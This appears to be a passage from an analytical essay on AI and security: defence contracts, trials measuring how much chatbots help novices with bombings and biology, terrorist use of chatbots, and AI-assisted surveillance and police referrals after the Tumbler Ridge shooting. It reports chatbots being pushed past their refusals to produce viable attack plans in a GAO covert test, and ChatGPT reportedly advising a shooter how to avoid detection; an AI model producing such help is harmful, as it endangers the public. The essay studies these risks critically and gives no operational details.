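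The main scientific evidence concerned a flask of spores that Ivins kept. The spores in the letters included several genetic variants. The FBI tested more than 1,000 laboratory samples for four of these variants, found all four in only eight samples, and traced those eight to the flask. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found these results consistent with the flask as the source but said that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory.

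If the FBI was right, a trusted-access programme would almost certainly have approved the attacker, since the Army had trusted him with anthrax. If it was wrong, the case shows how hard it is to identify who misused a shared stock of bacteria. Either way, a developer could require two people to approve the riskiest requests and have someone outside the team review the logs.

This supports declining some biodefence work but not most of it. The Google employees asked their company to refuse all classified work, which would rule out a secret project on vaccine-resistant anthrax but allow openly published vaccine research. In open research, other scientists can see what a team is doing and object. But secret laboratories may handle the most alarming intelligence about real weapons, and refusing them would leave them with worse tools.

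### Whether declining gives up influence

Supporters of staying involved reply that a company that leaves gives up its influence as well as its responsibility. After Google gave up Project Maven, Palantir took it over and Google could no longer influence how the project developed. A supplier that stays can dispute a contract term, improve a filter or warn that a model is unreliable. The 2025 contracts gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI formal ways to do this. According to The Intercept, the companies agreed to advise on AI strategy, forecast risks and take part in simulated crises with the department.

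Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now researcher, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of their own products. The influence of insiders is also hard to separate from outside pressure. OpenAI added its surveillance wording within days of a public backlash. Early reports showed uninstalls of ChatGPT rising by nearly 300% during the backlash, according to the EFF. Sam Altman conceded that the first version of the deal had been "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI could change the contract only because it was a party to it, but the customers who left may have influenced the change as much as its negotiators did.

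Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that staff who stay have less influence than they once did. Anthropic, which pushed hardest for its limits while it was a supplier, lost the customer. A supplier has little leverage unless it is prepared to leave. A company that declines therefore gives up the most where it could see the work and improve it, as in open vaccine research, and much less where it would supply a general model to a network it can't see.

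### Limits with some record of holding

A company can reliably stay out of a particular project because it knows whether it is taking part. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Two months later it signed the broader agreement, so the military may still use Gemini for related work. Company-wide pledges have a poorer record, and Google's promise on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years.

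Limits on where a model runs are also fairly robust. OpenAI does not supply its models for "edge" devices, such as a drone's own computer, so a drone that has lost its radio link can't use one. This limit doesn't depend on agreeing what "autonomous" means. But a connected drone could still take instructions from a model in a data centre, which is also the natural place to run mass surveillance.

Contractual exclusions are harder to judge. When Zvi wrote *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the military was still using Claude under Anthropic's original restrictions, with no known problems. That is good evidence that an agency can work within exclusions, but weak evidence that the military obeyed them.

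Logs have helped expose misuse when outsiders had the power to read them. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, including their correspondence with Americans. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A bad few weeks for mass surveillance* suggests requiring a warrant to search the collected messages for those Americans. The FBI logs its searches of this material, and Justice Department reviewers check the logs. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed that the reviewers had found improper searches for people arrested at protests in 2020 and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

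The FBI then changed its system so that staff had to opt in to searching this material, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The fall is substantial even though one large cyber investigation had inflated the first figure. The reviewers had a legal right to see the logs and a court to report to. Only the government can create such an arrangement, though an AI company can ask for one before it signs a contract.

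## How far AI helps people prepare mass-casualty attacks

Governments that want frontier models often point out that attackers can use them too. How much this matters depends on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. A bomber gains little from a chatbot that gives instructions he could have found in a library, but may gain a great deal if it saves him from a fatal mistake.

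### Measuring uplift

Researchers measure uplift by giving two similar groups the same task and letting only one use a model. They can report the result as a ratio or a difference, which may give very different impressions. If a model raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.2, but ten more people in every hundred succeed. If it raises the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the ratio is 3, but only two more people in every 10,000 succeed. A model can also save time for someone who would have succeeded anyway, which gives the police less time to notice them.

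The danger to the public also depends on how many people try. Suppose that 50 people in a decade seriously attempt to start an epidemic and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.05. If models multiply each person's chance by 1.4, that rises to 0.07. If easy access to advice also leads another 450 people to try, it rises to 0.7. Trials with volunteers can estimate how much models raise each person's chance, but not how many more people would try.

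### The GAO's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested commercial chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies that run them. On 18 November it released the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, requested the work.

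The investigators used survey and web-traffic data to pick the four most popular American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk (2026), they randomly assigned two of these to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they ran the experiment once on each platform. So only two of the four tests concerned a mass-casualty attack, and none concerned chemicals or pathogens.

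All four platforms refused at first. The investigators got past their safeguards with common techniques and had a usable plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. The GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which platform produced which plan.

The GAO then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and called them "largely viable". Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that a bomb-squad commander confirmed one of the explosive devices would detonate. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO changed some of its checks and left some instructions untested for safety, and that it assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

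The investigators also found errors in the plans. One plan proposed a date on which no event was taking place. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that, in the grid scenario, one platform put roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls around its target. The wrong date presumably came from one of the two bombing plans, the only ones with exact dates, although Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told Cybernews that both were "free of hallucinations". He may have meant only the technical instructions, which matter more because an attacker can look up a date.

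The test shows that in spring 2026 a determined person could get an ordinary chatbot to help plan a bombing. It is less clear how much of the planning the chatbots did, because the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. The GAO says the information was not new, but that the platforms combined it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". When Anthropic questioned whether the models had any advantage over ordinary searches, the GAO answered that measuring a gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The comparison with weeks or months may well be right, but it is an estimate, because nobody timed a second team that had only a search engine.

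### How the companies replied

Anthropic made this criticism most directly, objecting that without a baseline the GAO had no measure of uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The objection is correct, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in making it. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful and agreed that it had run too few trials for statistics or for ranking the platforms. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and that it asked for enough detail to reproduce the results.

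OpenAI complained that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from what the investigators supplied. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and conceded that three fell short of its policies. It replayed the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused those three. The GAO did not independently verify that check in its report.

Three failures in 325 is a rate of about 1%, but an attacker can keep asking. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, 300 requests would have a 95% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Real requests are not independent, since a person learns from each refusal, and one harmful answer is not a whole plan. Even so, a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to whether it will stop a patient attacker. Suspending the account after the first few suspicious requests would help more. In the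 GAO's test, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake, IBTimes UK reports.

SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that the GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. That may be a sensible general rule, but a domestic terrorist could easily buy a subscription.

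All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. The GAO had tested the consumer models available then, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but they are also more capable, so a failure of their safeguards could do more harm.

### Novices in a laboratory

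A proper comparison does exist for biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to do biology without a teacher, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 had the internet alone. The researchers switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so safeguards did not explain the result.

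The volunteers worked through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which volunteers had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

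The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore poor evidence that models don't help, but fairly good evidence that they did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

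Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without it, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight because they chose it after seeing the results, when the planned one had proved uninformative. For the whole central sequence, the same statistical model gives an estimate of only 1.3, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step of an attack would overstate the benefit.

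Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Those with access to AI models became less impressed with them over the eight weeks. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them.

The trial's organisers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. But the trial may understate the danger in other ways. The volunteers had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of those who had models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. The models also date from the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum,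 an industry body that AI developers set up, though the researchers say the funders had no authority over the design.

### Novices at a computer

A second study from the same month gave a much more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 novices to answer hard biology questions or write code for biological problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They report that novices with access to LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

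That figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the effect if read as a ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large improvement. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1% and experts 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well the novices did relative to them.

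The kind of work likely explains why the two studies differ. Newer models can't, because both studies gave people much the same ones, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a computer-based test, a novice can get full marks by copying a good answer from the model. On many of these tests the models working alone scored higher than the novices using them, so some novices would have done better to copy more. In a laboratory, a person who has the correct answer still has to keep the cells free of contamination, recognise when they are dying and work out which of many possible mistakes ruined a failed attempt.

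Both studies also suggest that models help most with finding and organising information. In one of Zhang's virology tasks, everybody received the scientific paper the answer depended on, and having a model no longer gave an advantage. The researchers think the paper already provided the help that a model would have given, although mistakes in the setup and some refusals by the models make this task harder to interpret. In Hong's trial, models helped people more with getting started than with finishing. An attacker like Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of written information but failed at production, would have gained less from such help than Zhang's headline figure suggests.

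Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with models had little trouble getting past safeguards. That figure counts people who gave no sign of trouble in what they wrote, which is weaker evidence than a direct answer to a question about it. The researchers say that whether their results transfer to laboratory work is "an urgent open question".

### Boko Haram and other attackers

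Volunteers in Massachusetts may not behave like terrorists. For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. According to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, the former members told her that both of the group's factions had used chatbots to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons, arrange supplies and help design explosive devices. They named six products, including ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek.

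By their account, foreign trainers, probably from the Islamic State network, brought laptops and paid subscriptions and taught selected commanders in groups, as Chow (2026) also reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*. Each faction then set up a unit to manage the tools and train others. According to ADF Magazine, commanders turned to AI when trenches around military bases stopped their attacks. Juelich concludes that members saw AI as a "go-to problem-solver". Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) takes her study as a sign that such groups now use AI in their operations as well as in propaganda.

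The evidence for all this is testimony from defectors. Juelich had no chat records or forensic evidence from the companies or from captured computers, and she says she could not confirm several of the claims. Former fighters may exaggerate, or blame foreigners and machines for what they did themselves. She also says her study cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's attacks, only that former members believed it did. Much of the testimony concerns 2024, when models were considerably weaker.

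Still, it would be surprising if 27 people had invented such similar accounts, and the uses they describe are ordinary. The accounts also show a limit of the trials. Boko Haram already knew how to make bombs, and its insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people over 17 years, most of them before it had any AI. Slightly improving the abilities of people who attack regularly could lead to more deaths than greatly improving those of novices who never act.

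HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the group's use of AI remains conventional, though some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. Other known cases are conventional too. Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, ABC News reports. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model and failed. These cases show that violent people consult chatbots, but not how many attacks would have failed or never begun without a chatbot. Because violent people consult them, investigators look for warnings in users' chats.

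### Where developers set their thresholds

Developers also gather evidence by testing models before release against capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own rules call for stronger safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, both Anthropic and OpenAI have distinguished between helping someone with basic training make a known weapon and helping an expert create a more dangerous one.

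A company can reach the lower threshold without being sure that its model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was that the model had given novices notable uplift in the company's own trials on acquiring bioweapons. Earlier trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants. Anthropic said at the time that it had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. By 2026 Anthropic was more definite, as in its warning about Fable 5.

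These judgements deserve some weight because the developers can test models without their safeguards, and because warning about their own products hurts sales. But a company that calls its model dangerous also advertises how capable it is and supports the case for trusted-access programmes that the company itself runs. Outsiders would trust the thresholds more if independent laboratories could repeat the trials behind them.

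### Explosives

The evidence of misuse is strongest for explosives, because the GAO's test and the accounts from Nigeria agree. Chatbots can help people plan bombings, and terrorists use them for this. Neither source shows that chatbots let bombers do something they could not do before. Chatbots most likely save them time and help with small practical problems that would once have required an experienced colleague. A lone attacker, who has no such colleague, may gain the most.

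A plotter who uses AI to plan an attack still has to buy materials, assemble them and go through with it, and each step gives investigators a chance to notice him. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits what is known about bombings. But planning with a chatbot does weaken one protection, because the plotter makes fewer suspicious enquiries among people who might report him.

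### Chemicals

Much less is known about chemical weapons. The GAO did not test them, both trials were in biology, and former Boko Haram members described conventional weapons. The few available figures concern refusals. A passage that skybrian, a links site, appears to have copied from a newspaper describes tests in which chatbots declined about 80% of prompts about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. If these figures are accurate, safeguards against chemical weapons need work, but they do not show that the chatbots' answers were correct or usable.

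Richard Danzig's remark that chemists can work from a recipe gives some reason to expect more uplift in chemistry than in biology, since it implies that written advice is more useful to chemists. But a person who can follow the recipe may not need a chatbot to explain it. A trial like Hong's, using harmless compounds that are about as hard to make as the dangerous ones, could resolve much of this uncertainty. No one has run such a trial, so a serious chemical risk from AI remains plausible but unmeasured.

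### Pathogens

The best measurements are for pathogens, but they cover models from mid-2025. Those models gave novices a great deal of help with written tasks and, judging by Hong's small trial, modest help with laboratory work. No comparable trial of the 2026 models seems to be public. Better models also won't remove a basic limit on testing. Steph Guerra of RAND pointed out in the Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times that nobody can test biology "end to end", because that would mean letting someone build a bioweapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for AI companies, adds that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically take slow and expensive laboratory experiments, whereas a jump in hacking ability shows up quickly on a computer.

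Trained biologists may be a larger worry than novices, though there are far fewer of them. They can recognise a wrong answer, ask better questions and carry out the advice, so the obstacles that held back Hong's volunteers would matter less to them. Both studies recruited novices, so neither measures how much an expert would gain.

Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who worked on Zhang's study, told the Financial Times that the coming year could bring "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". The published trials do not support that timetable for an untrained attacker. They are much weaker evidence against an attack by a skilled virologist using a current model without safeguards. A government preparing for epidemics has to consider that case even if it is very unlikely, because one successful attack could kill far more people than a bomb.

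## What AI adds to finding and stopping terrorists

Attackers who plan with a chatbot leave a record, and governments hope AI will help them find such records before an attack. An agency can use a model to review the files of people it already suspects, or to search a whole population for new suspects. The same model may be very useful for the first task and nearly useless for the second, because the number of false alarms depends mostly on how many innocent people the search covers.

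### Helping analysts with known suspects

A language model can translate and sort a suspect's seized files. It can also, for example, match different spellings of a name and find phone numbers that appear in older cases. An analyst can check each result against the original, so most mistakes only waste time. Omissions are more dangerous, because an analyst who reads only what the model selected will not notice what it missed.

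An agency can estimate how much relevant material a model has missed by having people read a sample of what it rejected. Suppose a model rejects 40,000 messages and analysts find 2 relevant ones in a random sample of 1,000. The 40,000 then probably include about 80 relevant messages, though an estimate based on only 2 finds could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Anthropic says Claude was already helping the Pentagon with intelligence analysis before their dispute. Police forces have described more routine uses in some detail. Global News' *‘Need to do things differently’* (2026) reports that about 800 employees of the Calgary Police Service have used Microsoft's Copilot in their daily work, including to write reports. The nearby Tsuut'ina Nation Police Service has software that drafts reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. Its crime analyst, Trish Pace, says the reports are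 more complete and take less time. These are users' impressions rather than measurements, and neither force was using the tools for counterterrorism.

Balfour Der, a defence lawyer in Calgary, worries that a model will fill gaps with words nobody said. In a terrorism case, an invented phrase in a translation could make a joke read as a threat. Someone who knows the language should therefore read the original before the police arrest anyone.

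The trial by Zhang and colleagues also provides some indirect evidence. Models greatly improved novices' answers to biology questions, mostly by helping them find and organise information, which is much of what analysts do. But analysts are trained, so they would probably gain less than the novices did.

### Searching a population for unknown plotters

Suppose that 100 of a country's 100 million residents are plotting attacks, and that a test flags 99% of plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else, which is far more accurate than anyone has reason to expect. The test would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be a plotter.

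A language model could then review everyone on the list. If it keeps 90% of the true hits and removes 99% of the false ones, about 89 plotters and 1,000 innocent people remain. Roughly one person in 12 on the list is then a plotter, and the two checks have missed 11 of the original 100 plotters.

The second check greatly reduces the work that follows. If an investigator needs 20 hours to look into each person, the first list would take about 2 million hours, or a year's work for some 1,100 people, while the second would take 12 people a year. Many detectives would be glad of a lead with a one-in-12 chance of being right. This reduction is the best argument for using AI in such a search, since no agency could afford to have people read 100,000 files.

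However, the calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, so that an innocent person flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. In practice the same facts would often mislead both. A journalist who interviews militants, for example, has contacts, travel and messages that all look suspicious. If the second check removed only half of the false hits, 50,000 innocent people would remain, and about one in 560 of the people still flagged would be a plotter.

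A second check would be more independent of the first if it used different information. The agency might flag people by their travel and purchases, then have the model read their messages. But the model would then be reading the private messages of about 100,000 innocent people to find 99 guilty ones.

The search also requires data on everyone, because the agency needs ordinary residents' records to tell how a plotter differs from them. Anthropic's exclusion of mass domestic surveillance would therefore forbid the search, no matter how accurate the model became.

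The 99% figure would also be hard to confirm. An agency would have to develop its test on the plotters it had already caught, who may be more careless than the rest. A test that recognised all of them might still miss someone who worked alone, paid cash and left his phone at home.

The same test does much better on a small group with a higher proportion of plotters. Suppose the police identify 1,000 contacts of a bomb-maker, 10 of whom belong to his cell. The first check alone would flag nearly all of the 10 and about one innocent person. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent contacts would still wrongly flag only about 50 people. An agency that starts from a known suspect can therefore use a far less accurate model than one that screens the whole population.

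### The bulk collection of American phone records

The NSA secretly collected nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies to look for terrorists. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, examined the results and reported on the programme in January 2014. The president appoints the Board's members, who have security clearances. Its chairman summarised the findings for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014).

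The records contained the numbers, time and length of each call but not what anyone said. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and so on, up to three steps away. If each number had 100 contacts, one search could cover a million numbers.

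The government hoped to uncover terrorist networks faster and more completely. The board concluded that the programme had shown "only minimal value". It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and none in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

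The records gave investigators extra leads on people they already suspected, but these largely duplicated what the FBI could collect itself. They also helped to show that some foreign plots had no connection with the United States, so agencies could concentrate on more urgent cases. The board accepted that this was useful but doubted that Americans should give up all their phone records for help with cases that did not threaten the country. Two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with two of the twelve recommendations and with parts of the analysis.

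Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015. The agencies had the call records of most of a country for years and got little from them that they could not have got by asking phone companies about particular suspects. This failure is not a direct test of what AI could do now, because analysts started from a suspect's number and did not rank the population by resemblance to past terrorists. A modern model could also combine call records with locations, purchases and messages. But anyone who proposes a larger search should have to explain why it would do better. The board took the same view of the burden of proof, following the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

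### Section 702 and surveillance of chosen foreigners

The board was much more favourable to Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' messages. Its unanimous 2014 report on the programme judged it valuable. In 2023 the board again concluded that the United States is safer with the programme than without it, but that it poses serious risks to privacy, according to IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*. Lawfare reports that the majority called it "highly valuable", including for counterterrorism. Two members refused to sign the 2023 report, but The Washington Times (2023) reports that all five agreed on the programme's value.

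Under Section 702, unlike the phone records programme, an agency chooses each foreigner it wants to monitor, so the work is closer to investigating known suspects than to searching a population. Section 702 also collects what people write and say, which is more informative than a list of calls. The board's findings don't show how much each advantage contributed, and neither involves AI. But the findings do suggest that a model would be more useful for reading the messages of chosen targets than for sifting everyone's phone records.

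In 2023 the board found that the government had not shown comparable value for searching the collected messages for information about Americans. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on these searches, points out that the FBI had struggled to give examples of what they uniquely added to criminal investigations, and that the government could not identify a single prosecution that arose from them. It also notes that the board had received little justification for the value of close to 5 million such searches.

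A search can help without leading to a prosecution, for instance by showing that a suspicious contact is harmless. Officials who defend the searches also gained support from an April 2026 report by the board's own staff. The staff found that Section 702 still provides significant intelligence and that recent reforms have improved compliance, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). They also warned that the steep fall in the FBI's searches for Americans might reflect hesitation, and that investigators could miss threats as a result.

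That is possible, but a fall in searches is not evidence of a missed attack. The board also had only one of its usual five members left, and it needs three for a quorum. Its earlier findings deserve more weight because members who had seen the classified evidence agreed on the programme's value even though they disagreed about policy.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

AI companies hold a different kind of record. People sometimes tell a chatbot in plain words what they would never write in a letter, and the company can read it without the government's help. OpenAI searches its users' conversations for signs of violence, using classifiers and reasoning models among other tools, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Trained staff then review the accounts that the software flags. One serious failure has made unusually many details of this population search public.

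On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Her motive remained unclear, so the attack may not have been terrorism, but the problem of recognising an attacker in advance is the same.

OpenAI had found Van Rootselaar's account eight months earlier. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that automated software detected the account in June 2025 and that staff then reviewed it (O'Leary, 2026). *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated the case, according to the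 report, and some urged the company's leaders to tell the police.

OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. At the time, it referred users to the police only for "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it did not think this case met that threshold. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* also describes the threshold. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine Mother Jones later reported that the banned account had discussed attacking a real, famous shopping mall, and that Van Rootselaar opened a second account, on which ChatGPT advised her how to avoid detection. If that report is right, OpenAI's judgement looks worse. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on the article.

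OpenAI confirms that she had a second account and says it discovered this only after the police released her name. The company's system for catching banned users who return had missed her.

The website Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI had a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention its concerns about the shooter. The next day it asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the force confirmed OpenAI contacted it after the attack.

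It is hard to say whether an earlier report would have prevented the shooting. Mint's *Canada school shooting* reports that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns, had detained her more than once for assessment, and had taken guns from the house and later returned them. They might have treated a report from OpenAI as just another addition to her record.

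But this is also the best argument for making the report. OpenAI had violent messages and the police knew about the guns, but neither knew what the other did. Because the two pieces of evidence were independent, together they would have indicated a much higher risk than either did alone.

### The changes OpenAI made, and those Canada considered

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary says that OpenAI had begun changing its rules several months earlier. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider telling the police, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She writes that OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's first account to the police under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

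Solomon complained that he had not seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Solomon also asked OpenAI to re-examine the messages it had flagged over the previous year. Sam Altman later apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

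Changes to the law have been slower. Two weeks after the attack, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to include chatbots in its planned online harms law. By the end of April, the government had not decided whether to include them. Solomon said that "hard cases make bad laws" and wanted to see OpenAI's information first, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. His colleague Marc Miller, who was leading work on the bill, called the failure "fundamentally a human error", since the software had flagged the account and people had decided not to report it.

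The courts may decide sooner whether AI companies must report dangerous users. On 21 September British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman, arguing that the company had a duty to warn the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company. That month the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies and the people who run them could be held accountable.

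Outsiders still know little about how OpenAI makes these decisions. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company in September to produce documents about its policies and its dealings with the shooter. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### False alarms in reporting users to the police

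Reporting every violent conversation to the police would catch more attackers, but AI companies face the same base-rate problem as intelligence agencies. Attackers are so rare that most reports would be about harmless people. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, including novelists who write about murder, angry people who say things they don't mean, and frightened people who ask about attacks in the news.

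Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning serious violence. Its software flags 80% of them and 0.01% of everyone else, which gives 400 correct flags and 50,000 false ones. Reviewers then pass on 75% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones to the police. The police receive 1,300 reports, of which 300 are correct.

After a tragedy, the company tells its reviewers to be less strict about which hits they pass on. They now pass on 90% of the true hits and 5% of the false ones, so the police receive 360 correct reports and 2,500 mistaken ones. The police learn of 60 more attackers, but 1,500 more innocent people come under suspicion, or 25 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that if the police make careful enquiries first, but they might not if armed officers go straight to the door.

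OpenAI has given the distress such visits cause as a reason for avoiding too many reports. Reporting too readily may also drive away people who would otherwise have talked to the chatbot about violent thoughts and accepted advice to seek help. A careful plotter can run an open-weight model on his own computer, where no company sees what he writes.

Not every attacker is careful, though. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before he stabbed three classmates in May 2025. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police. In both cases the warning was in a company's records, but such warnings are much easier to recognise after an attack, when investigators know whose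 conversations to read.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the number compares with earlier quarters. Without the outcomes, it is unclear whether OpenAI is appropriately selective or still misses most of the people it should report.

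The company supported its claim with two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI told the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was playing along with a story.

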